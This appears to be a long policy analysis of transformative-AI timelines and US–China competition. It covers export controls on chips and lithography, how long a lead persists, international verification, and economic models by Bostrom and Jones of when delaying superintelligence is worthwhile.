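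Even a signed agreement might not settle what the two governments would allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A covers monitoring and destroying compute at length but says very little about how the countries would decide which uses to permit. If they disagreed about raising the capability ceiling, their only way to resolve the dispute would be to threaten to end the deal. Plan A's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

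### Whether there is time to negotiate

Arms control talks have varied in length. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969 and signed agreements two and a half years later, in May 1972. The first START treaty took nine years, from 1982 to 1991. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, in 2009 and 2010, when they already had two decades of experience with inspections.

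The US–Soviet arms talks of 1969–72 are probably the best comparison for an initial AI agreement. They could produce results fairly quickly partly because satellites could count missile launchers. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Astral Codex Ten says the equipment to check this would take one to two years to prepare. Engineers could develop it during the negotiations, so if serious talks began in early 2027 and took as long as the arms talks did, an agreement could start in the second half of 2029.

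That would be too late if transformative AI arrived in late 2028 and early enough if it arrived in 2032. For the earliest dates, governments would need something much simpler, such as a temporary ban on large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a full agreement based on such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². This is drastic, since DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the restrictions in stages, which would let governments begin before they had agreed on everything.

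Waiting makes verification harder because chips spread and, as algorithms improve, a secret project needs fewer of them. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their system would work if governments adopted it then, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. Axios' *First look* lists further obstacles to Plan A, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China.

The United States can act before there is a treaty, and Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers would slow down somewhat even before Beijing answered, because they learn so much from American models. If Beijing refused, the United States could speed up again and would have lost at most part of its lead. This approach suits an arrival around 2029 better than Plan A does, provided that American companies agree to inspections from the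 start, because China can't match a slowdown it can't check.

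## What changes if transformative AI is ten or more years away

If transformative AI arrives in late 2036 or after, governments will have had time to negotiate a treaty and build the equipment to verify it. The follower will also have had time to overtake the leader. Ten years ago nobody had published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and Anthropic did not exist. A lead of six or seven months in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence about who will be ahead in 2038.

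### How long a lead lasts

Copying tends to return a lead to its usual length, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. If nothing else about the two countries' speeds changes, Gan's equation implies that the fraction of any change in the lead that remains after *t* months is

*e*^(−*st*/*L*)

where *L* is the usual lead in months and *s* is the share of the follower's speed that comes from diffusion.

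Suppose a burst of extra spending lengthens the American lead from six months to nine, and both countries then go back to their old speeds. Most of the extra three months soon disappears:

| Share of China's speed from diffusion | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 months | 27 days | 8 days | under a day |
| 50% | 1.1 months | 5 days | under a day | nothing |

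The formula also applies to pauses. If the United States paused for three months in 2027, its lead would have almost fully recovered by 2033, provided it kept its advantages in chips and research. With a long timeline, a sprint or a short pause today matters much less than the factors that determine how fast each country moves over the decade.

Those speeds could change a lot in ten years. Forethought thinks that by 2035 other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies, possibly after a brief "AI winter" in which progress stalls and investors lose interest. If the new leader were also American, the United States could keep its lead, but the company that had raced in 2026 would have gained little from it.

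Transformative AI may also come from a new method, in which case years of experience with language models might be of little use. An advantage in computing power would probably carry over better, because whoever has more chips can test more ideas, whatever the method.

At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, some leading Chinese researchers assessed China's chances of catching up with the US in AI. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. His warning is more believable because his company had just raised money on the Hong Kong stock market, which gave him good reason to sound confident. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought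 China could realistically catch up in three to five years, but he called the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical obstacle.

If the yearly chance of overtaking stayed constant, a chance of under 20% over five years would become under 36% over ten. The yearly chance probably won't stay constant, because it depends on whether China gets those machines.

### When China could make its own advanced chips

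Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they can print finer patterns in fewer steps (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and none has entered China since the Netherlands blocked a sale in 2019 under American pressure.

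Chinese chipmakers get around this by exposing each layer several times with DUV machines. That takes longer and spoils more chips, but it lets them make chips of the generation known as 7 nanometres. Taiwan's TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones.

China has bought many DUV machines while it still could. Chinese factories have 343 of ASML's immersion models, according to a Centre for Technology & Statecraft count reported in *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026). About 270 of these are a model that the 2023 Dutch controls didn't cover. Chinese buyers could import it without a licence until September 2024, and some deliveries could still get approval after that. They took roughly 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 and 68% in 2025, for a total of more than $13 billion.

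To expand without ASML, China needs machines of its own. Recent forecasts disagree about when it will have them:

| Forecaster | Domestic immersion DUV | Domestic EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale use in the mid-2030s | Large-scale use in the late 2030s |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in 2028–31 | Unlikely before about 2036 |

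The first two rows come from Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, and the third from TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Patel's dates look much earlier than the others partly because "pre-commercial" is an easy standard to meet. Low and colleagues point out that ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. If China had pre-commercial machines in 2030 and needed the same 13 years, it would reach commercial production in 2043.

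A UBS analyst compared China's present EUV technology to ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. At ASML's pace, China would reach commercial production in 2041. It should move somewhat faster, because it knows which technical route worked and has generous state funding. But ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components. China has to replace many of those suppliers as well as ASML itself.

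The forecast by Low and colleagues is probably too late for DUV. It starts from ASML's history, and it came out a month before news that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines in small numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with 130 from ASML. Making 20 machines would still fall far short of making them reliably and cheaply enough to equip an industry. China's EUV prototype has not yet produced any chips.

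Goldman Sachs expects China to meet 66% of its own demand for silicon wafers at 7 nanometres and below in 2035, up from 8% in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸先進製程自給率衝高 高盛預估2035年將增至66%*. The bank forecasts that domestic supply will grow by 46% a year and demand by 17%. It also expects the yield, or share of chips that work, at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to rise from 23% in 2026 to 75% in 2035. This alone would give SMIC more than three times as many usable chips from each wafer.

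China could be 66% self-sufficient in chips and still be behind, because the figure measures supply against China's own demand and counts a 7-nanometre wafer the same as a 2-nanometre one. Hsiao (2026) writes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese chipmakers' strong results this year came largely from older kinds of chip, and that the gap remains in lithography, precision measurement and the most advanced chips.

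Still, growth of 46% a year would multiply domestic supply by 44 in a decade. By 2036 China could have very large numbers of mediocre AI chips, and the quantity might partly make up for their lower quality. China would probably not have EUV at scale until several years later.

### Export controls for arrival in three, six and twelve years

Chip controls take about two years to affect Chinese models because a company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install new chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. Equipment controls take about five years because the buyer would first have had to install the machines and make chips with them. The EUV ban of 2019, for example, was visibly limiting SMIC by 2023. Controls on memory chips and design software take between two and five years.

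China's stock of DUV machines could make the wait longer. Given enough other equipment, each of the common ASML machines could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year comparable to Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026). The 270 machines of that model could in theory support 27 million, while the research firm TrendForce expects shipments of about five million high-end AI chips in China this year. Many of the machines make other products, so the spare capacity is smaller than these figures suggest, but a ban on new machines might still have little effect for several years. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft also wants to restrict spare parts and servicing at advanced factories, which could work much sooner because it would affect machines China already has.

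The next table compares the effects of controls adopted now for three arrival dates.

| | Late 2029 (3 years) | Late 2032 (6 years) | Late 2038 (12 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for chip controls to affect Chinese models | about 1 year | about 4 years | about 10 years, with a shrinking effect |
| Time for equipment controls to affect them | none | up to 1 year | up to 7 years |
| China's self-sufficiency at 7 nm and below | about 19% | about 35% | probably over 66% |
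| Nvidia accelerators not sold to China | 3 million | 6 million | 13 million |
| Extra Chinese chipmaking that the controls provoke | mostly too late to matter | some domestic DUV | possibly domestic EUV |

The self-sufficiency figures for 2029 and 2032 assume that the share grows at a steady rate between Goldman's two dates. The sales figures are a rough extension of Nvidia's recent lost sales in China. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators there in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to the market researcher IDC in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. That is a loss of about 530,000 in six months. The later losses are almost certainly too high, because Huawei, which shipped 572,000 accelerators in the same six months, would have taken some of those customers anyway.

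Equipment makers lose sales too. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 41% in 2024 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, though China's earlier stockpiling may explain some of the drop.

If transformative AI arrives in three years, the case for chip controls is stronger than the case for equipment controls. American chips are on course to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, so the US could withhold a lot of compute that China would not have time to replace. A ban on new chipmaking machines would have almost no effect by 2029. If transformative AI arrives in six years, chip controls have longer to work, and equipment controls may just begin to matter.

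If transformative AI is 12 years away, export controls on chipmaking equipment matter more than controls on chips. An AI chip is out of date within a few years, but a lithography machine can keep making new chips for much longer, and local engineers can learn from it how to build the next one. If China can make most of its own chips by 2035, refusing to sell it American chips will deprive it of relatively little, though refusing to sell it better machines could still keep its chips several generations behind.

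A government confident of a long timeline could sell chips to China now and stop when takeoff looked close. The sales would bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. But the chips already sold would keep working, and the government would have to see takeoff coming about two years in advance. Officials who couldn't have predicted this year's acceleration would have trouble doing that.

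Critics of export controls also argue that they push China to build its own supply. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claims that years of tightening controls have sped up China's move away from American chips. The claim has some merit, since a Chinese AI company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to put up with Huawei's software. But Beijing adopted its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, four years before Washington restricted Huawei. When the Trump administration agreed to license more Nvidia chips, Beijing limited the imports to protect its push for self-reliance.

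The same newspaper quotes observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules (Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). If they are right, looser controls would not win the market back, and tighter ones would cause little switching that isn't already under way. The incentive to switch is a real drawback of controls, especially over 12 years, but the United States has probably already suffered most of the harm.

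### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, think that many disputes about AI policy are disputes about the future. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, reprinted as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask three questions. Will progress accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time? Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs? Is China racing for the frontier, or planning to imitate what others invent and sell it cheaply? The two answers to each question combine to give eight possible worlds, each with its own policy.

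| Progress | Catching up | China | Their suggestions for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible, seek mutual restraint |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the frontier and pace development so that safety keeps up |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier, but put more effort into defences against AI-enabled attacks |
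| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead for defences and safeguards, or consider holding back |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Invest steadily, adopt AI quickly, keep export controls that slow China |
| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and shared prosperity |
| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad; export controls help little and may backfire |
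| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, largely with open models |

Export controls are most useful in the first row, where computing power is scarce and being first may be decisive. They matter less where copying is easy. Controls on American chips are close to useless if China can catch up because it has built its own chips, but they can still delay it somewhat if it catches up through distillation or theft.

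The present situation seems closest to the second row. Superintelligence looks possible, the compute gap makes catching up fairly hard, and China's government is not yet racing. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States would have room to restrain itself in such a world. They also warn that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States got there first.

The framework has no axis for time, which makes it harder to apply to a long timeline. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, the world might spend a decade in the lower half of the table and then move suddenly to the upper half. A government that had spent that decade selling chips and equipment abroad, as the seventh row suggests, would be badly prepared for the first row. Sullivan and Feldman partly address this by advising officials to pick the world they think most likely, then test each policy against the dangerous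 ones by asking whether they could reverse it if they turned out to be wrong. Chip sales do poorly on that test and equipment sales do even worse, since buyers keep what they have bought.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) used the framework to argue against Sullivan's own position. In December 2025, President Trump had agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best, and Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Brookings replied that the strictest controls made sense only if larger models would soon lead to superintelligence. By February 2026, scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", models from different companies had become hard to tell apart, and Zhipu had built a capable coding model entirely on Chinese chips. If so, controls merely shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market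 and left it to their Chinese competitors.

Later results are hard to reconcile with the premise that AI progress has stalled or that AI products are interchangeable. In October, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In November, Anthropic's best model scored 18 points higher than the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index.

Someone who expects a long timeline for other reasons could still accept the conditional claim in the title. Even then, the terms of the H200 licences look generous. They allow China to buy up to one H200 for every two sold to American customers, while the present American advantage in AI compute is about 16 to one. A much lower cap would keep some of the revenue and give away less of that advantage.

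### Whether adoption matters more than being first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through their whole economy. One of his examples is the late nineteenth century, when Germany was ahead in chemicals but the United States became the leading economic power by training large numbers of mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools across many industries. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology supports a similar conclusion.

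Wider adoption could outweigh a better model. Suppose American AI makes a firm 50% more productive and 30% of the economy uses it, while Chinese AI makes a firm 40% more productive and 60% of the economy uses it. The average productivity gain would be 15% in the United States and 24% in China. A six-month lead at the frontier would do little to close that gap.

If Ding is right, both sides of the argument about racing exaggerate how much a few months matter. A country would gain little by reaching a new capability slightly earlier and lose little by delaying one for safety. It would do better to train people, bring AI into factories and hospitals, and make its systems trustworthy enough for cautious institutions to use. Sullivan and Feldman would also use American development finance to build data centres abroad, because China already offers poorer countries technology together with loans.

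Export controls still matter on this view, because adoption also needs chips. Goldman expects China to spend about $474 billion on chips for running AI models in 2030, 2.3 times as much as on chips for training them. A shortage would slow both Chinese businesses and Chinese laboratories. But wider American controls might persuade other Asian countries to buy Chinese hardware, and the United States would then lose some of the foreign adoption it wanted.

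The adoption view fits a long timeline best if there is never a fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff followed a slow decade, the country with the leading AI companies might pull far ahead while other countries were still reorganising. Widespread adoption would still help a country by giving it more robots, better-protected software and officials used to working with AI, but the country would also need to stay reasonably close to the frontier.

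### Which arrival date is better

Long timelines give society longer to prepare for transformative AI. The Forethought note started from the natural assumption that this leads to a better future, but trying to quantify the effect called that assumption into question. For each of its three dates for fully automated AI research, the note estimates the value of the future if AI does not take over.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
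|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A current American front-runner | Probably the US, perhaps with a new company or a government project | The US or China, about equally likely |
| Takeoff | Fast, mostly through better software | Slower | Probably slowest |
| Value of the future (Mia) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future (Will) | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each value is roughly the chance of a future close to the best possible one. It is the product of four probabilities:

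- that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources;
- that the world avoids other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a great-power war;
- that enough of the people with power have good values;
- that they don't go wrong when they reflect on those values or bargain with people who hold different ones.

For 2027, Mia's figures are 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, which gives 0.21. (Mia's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2045 still comes last.)

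On the first factor, a later date lowers the risk from the United States but raises the risk from China. A fast takeoff in 2027 would make it easier for a few Americans to seize power, and Mia puts that risk at 22% if the United States gains a decisive advantage. By 2045 it falls to 7%, because takeoff is slower and institutions are better prepared. But China becomes more likely to gain the advantage, and Mia thinks that would lead to extreme concentration of power half the time. Multiplying these risks by Mia's odds that each country gains the advantage gives about 19 percentage points from the United States and five from China in 2027, and about two and 25 in 2045. The total is similar in both years and lowest in 2035, at around 20 points.

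These totals depend heavily on the assumption that Chinese dominance would be so much worse, and on political judgments about both countries two decades from now. The other factors are even less certain. Mia gives people a 50% chance of reflecting well in 2027, 55% in 2035 and 40% in 2045. If the 2045 figure were also 55%, that year would come out slightly ahead of 2027. Will says he is especially unsure about this factor.

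The values also leave out the risk of an AI takeover. Forethought expects this risk to be lower on longer timelines, partly because a slower takeoff would let researchers use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones for longer. This difference in risk could easily outweigh the differences in the table. People who think takeover is the main danger therefore have good reason to prefer longer timelines, while those who worry mostly about Chinese dominance may prefer shorter ones.

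Forethought estimates that preventing an AI takeover in 2035 would do more good than preventing one in 2027. On Mia's numbers, a researcher would have to reduce the risk of a 2027 takeover by about 1.3 percentage points to do as much good as reducing the risk of a 2035 takeover by one point. On Will's numbers, the figure is about 1.5. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once may well achieve the larger reduction, because few people are working on the problem and many of them know the leading companies well. Donors probably can't, since new projects take years to absorb large sums, so Forethought advises them to plan for dates nearer 2035. For work on preventing coups or improving public debate, which is useful only if AI doesn't take over, it tentatively favours planning for dates as late as 2045.

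## What delay costs and how to choose when the arrival date is unknown

Slowing down postpones the benefits of transformative AI as well as its dangers. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and a superintelligent AI might be able to cure most diseases and reverse ageing. If it could prevent all of these deaths, a six-month delay would result in 31 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. The delay would save about as many people on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.4 percentage points.

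The economic cost could also be large. If transformative AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, a six-month delay would leave incomes about 4% lower. People would still reach any given standard of living, but six months later.

A delay would cost AI companies revenue. If revenue kept growing eightfold a year, a company that fell six weeks behind would earn about a fifth less at any given moment. If only that company slowed down, much of the money would go to its competitors, so it would lose far more than society would. If every company slowed down, each would keep more of its customers, but those customers would have to wait longer for better models.

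A longer wait also prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a well-behaved superintelligence might help to prevent. Bostrom expects these dangers to grow just before superintelligence arrives, when specialised AI could help people make bioweapons or run swarms of drones. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by enough to outweigh the added risk from other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and a launch today has an 80% chance of being safe. A year's wait is then worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 0.08 percentage points.

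### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, asked in *The AI Dilemma* how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. The paper starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as a 6% fall in consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be equivalent to a 12% fall, and society should not use it.

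As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption. Society should therefore stop using the AI when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = *g*/*δ*

where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. In the first example, the ratio has to rise from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, a doubling of consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Society would then use the AI for 40 years, consume 55 times as much and accept a 33% risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, it would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

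In a second version, society faces the whole risk when it adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk Jones finds worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite consumption makes people only a limited amount happier, so it justifies little risk. Longer lives can justify more risk. In this model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a person can sensibly accept some risk of dying now in return for a lower risk of dying later. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical gains rather than greater wealth.

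Jones says that his figures for yearly risk are invented. A more serious weakness is that he compares using the AI with never using it. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work lowers the risk, but his model doesn't include that option. In the case with *γ* at 2 and half the death rate, society should accept any risk up to 29% if it has to choose now or never. But if the risk today is 20%, Jones's formula implies that waiting a year is better than using the AI now, provided the wait lowers the risk by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

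Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* points to another large assumption, that society can decide collectively about AI. A country with a rival controls only part of that decision.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below 97% would be acceptable by this measure. If superintelligence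 added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

These figures again compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile while the risk falls faster than people die who would otherwise have benefited. Without any discounting of the future, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

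(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards and *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom uses 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁. If the risk falls by 10% of its level each year, *k* is 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. The best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
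|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and safety work makes steady but modest progress. Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

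Bostrom's constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 1/40 a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but only about 62 million actually die. Many people alive today are young and will mostly die much later than this rate implies. With real death rates, the 19% threshold falls to about 7%, and the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years.

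### A pause just before launch

Bostrom thinks safety research will be most productive once researchers have the finished system. In his more detailed model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after superintelligence becomes possible, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. Those 3.6 months lower the risk by 30%, which is more than five years of earlier work would at 5% a year. The next table gives the best length of pause if safety work done before superintelligence becomes possible lowers the risk by 5% a year.

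| Time until superintelligence is possible | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

For a given level of risk today, a shorter timeline tends to require a longer pause, because researchers have less time to reduce the risk beforehand. This supports slowing down on short timelines, but only near the end of development. If Bostrom's decision-maker could also speed up development, the best plan would often be to reach superintelligence quickly and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

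That advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom has no measurements. It also assumes that a finished but unreleased system is safe to study, whereas in Gan's hazard model, pausing late in takeoff leaves people living with a very dangerous system. Bostrom's calculations also leave out rivals. A country that hurried to the threshold with another country six months behind could not safely pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leader to pause by using up its lead, partly because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

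### What Bostrom leaves out

The strongest objection to Bostrom's conclusions is that he counts only the life expectancy of people alive now. He notes that his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that dies, so the 97% result would justify killing 97% of people today to let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, which few people would accept. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his model, where a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

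In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations and what people want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. That would be very hard to carry out, but Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all.

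In reply to similar criticism online, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse this way of valuing the future all things considered. He thinks it deserves study as one part of a more complicated view, and that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit expected readers to forget these qualifications and remember only that acceleration was desirable. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a pause near the end might make sense.

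How much we lose by delaying depends greatly on whose interests we count. The next table shows how far the risk would have to fall to justify a one-year delay if the risk today were 20% and there were no rival.

| How we value the delay | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's model | 1.9 percentage points |
| Bostrom's model with real death rates | 0.5 points |
| Jones's model, with *γ* at 2 and half the death rate | 0.3 points |
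| Humanity's survival only, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers | 0.08 points |

Even on Bostrom's figures, a year of safety work that lowered the risk from 20% to 18% would justify the delay. Old, sick and poor people lose more by waiting, as Bostrom emphasises, and might reasonably want a larger reduction. But if safety work is at all productive, competition from a rival is usually a stronger reason not to delay than the postponement of AI's benefits.

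### An invented example with a rival

The following example adds a rival. All its numbers are invented. Let *r* be the risk of a catastrophe, *q* the chance that the rival arrives first and *v* the worth of that outcome. A safe victory of one's own is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*(1 − *v*))

Suppose a six-month delay lowers *r* from 0.30 to 0.25 but raises *q* from 0.10 to 0.25.

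| Worth of a rival's victory (*v*) | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.656 |
| 0.57 | 0.670 | 0.669 |
| 0.7 | 0.679 | 0.694 |

Delaying is slightly worse than not delaying if a rival's victory would be half as good as one's own, and better if it would be 70% as good. The two choices are equally good at about 57%. People who agree about every risk can therefore disagree about whether to delay because they have different opinions of the rival.

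We then have to subtract the cost of the delay itself, *c*. The break-even point becomes

*v* = 1 − (0.05 − *c*) / 0.1175

With real death rates, six months of delay loses about 0.003 on this scale, and the break-even point rises to 0.60. With Bostrom's death rate, the loss is about 0.009 and the break-even point is 0.65. If also counting lost income and other dangers brought the total loss to 0.02, the break-even point would be 0.74.

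The result is more sensitive to what the delay achieves. If six months of safety work lowered *r* only to 0.28, delay would be worthwhile only if *v* were above 0.82, even before subtracting any costs. Keeping a larger lead can make a slowdown much easier to justify. If it kept *q* down to 0.15, delay would come out slightly ahead before costs even if a rival's victory were worth nothing.

The formula also assumes that both countries are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival's risk is 0.40 whatever the leader does. With *v* at 0.7, racing is then worth 0.672 and delay 0.668, so delay goes from slightly better than racing to slightly worse.

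### Adding the arrival date

A policy that lengthens the lead helps only if the extra lead still exists when transformative AI arrives. In another invented example, a policy adds six months to the lead. The extra lead has an 80% chance of lasting until arrival on a short timeline and a 20% chance on a long one. If each timeline has a 50% probability, the expected extra lead at arrival is 6 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or three months.

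| Probability of a short timeline | Expected extra lead at arrival | Share that comes from the short timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 months | 50% |
| 50% | 3.0 months | 80% |
| 80% | 4.1 months | 94% |

Someone who thinks a short timeline is unlikely may still want to prepare for one. If preparation brings four times as much benefit in a short timeline as in a long one, a short timeline with a probability of 20% accounts for half of the expected benefit. If each month of lead is also worth twice as much there, because takeoff is faster, the share rises to two-thirds.

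How likely the extra lead is to survive depends on the policy. A lead gained through a burst of spending would probably have less than a 20% chance of surviving a long timeline, because rivals would soon erode it by copying. Controls on chipmaking equipment work slowly, so they could do better on a long timeline than on a short one. A government therefore has to choose its methods for the dates it considers likely. Forecasters' probabilities for arrival by late 2032 range from under 40% to well over 50%, though for different milestones.

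### What a wrong timeline costs

Acting on a short timeline when the true one is long wastes effort and can have lasting effects. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. Hurried rules could add paperwork without reducing the danger, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Acting on a long timeline when the true one is short leaves a country without the safeguards it needs or the time to build them.

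| Policy adopted now | If the true timeline is long | If the true timeline is short |
|---|---|---|
| Race | The lead fades, and rivals may have started racing too | The country may arrive first, with less safety work done |
| Pause for a year | A later pause may be harder to achieve | Researchers gain time, but the rival may overtake |
| Restrict chip sales | Companies lose sales, and China makes more of its own chips | China lacks compute that it can't replace in time |
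| Wait for more evidence | The country loses some years of preparation | Models are easy to steal and nobody can verify a slowdown |

Suppose that failing to prepare for a short timeline does *n* times as much harm as preparing for one when the timeline turns out to be long. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of a short timeline is above 1/(1 + *n*). This threshold is 17% if *n* is 5, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful. No one has measured *n*, but it is probably well above 1 for protection against theft, because a country can't take back a stolen model but can relax excessive security later.

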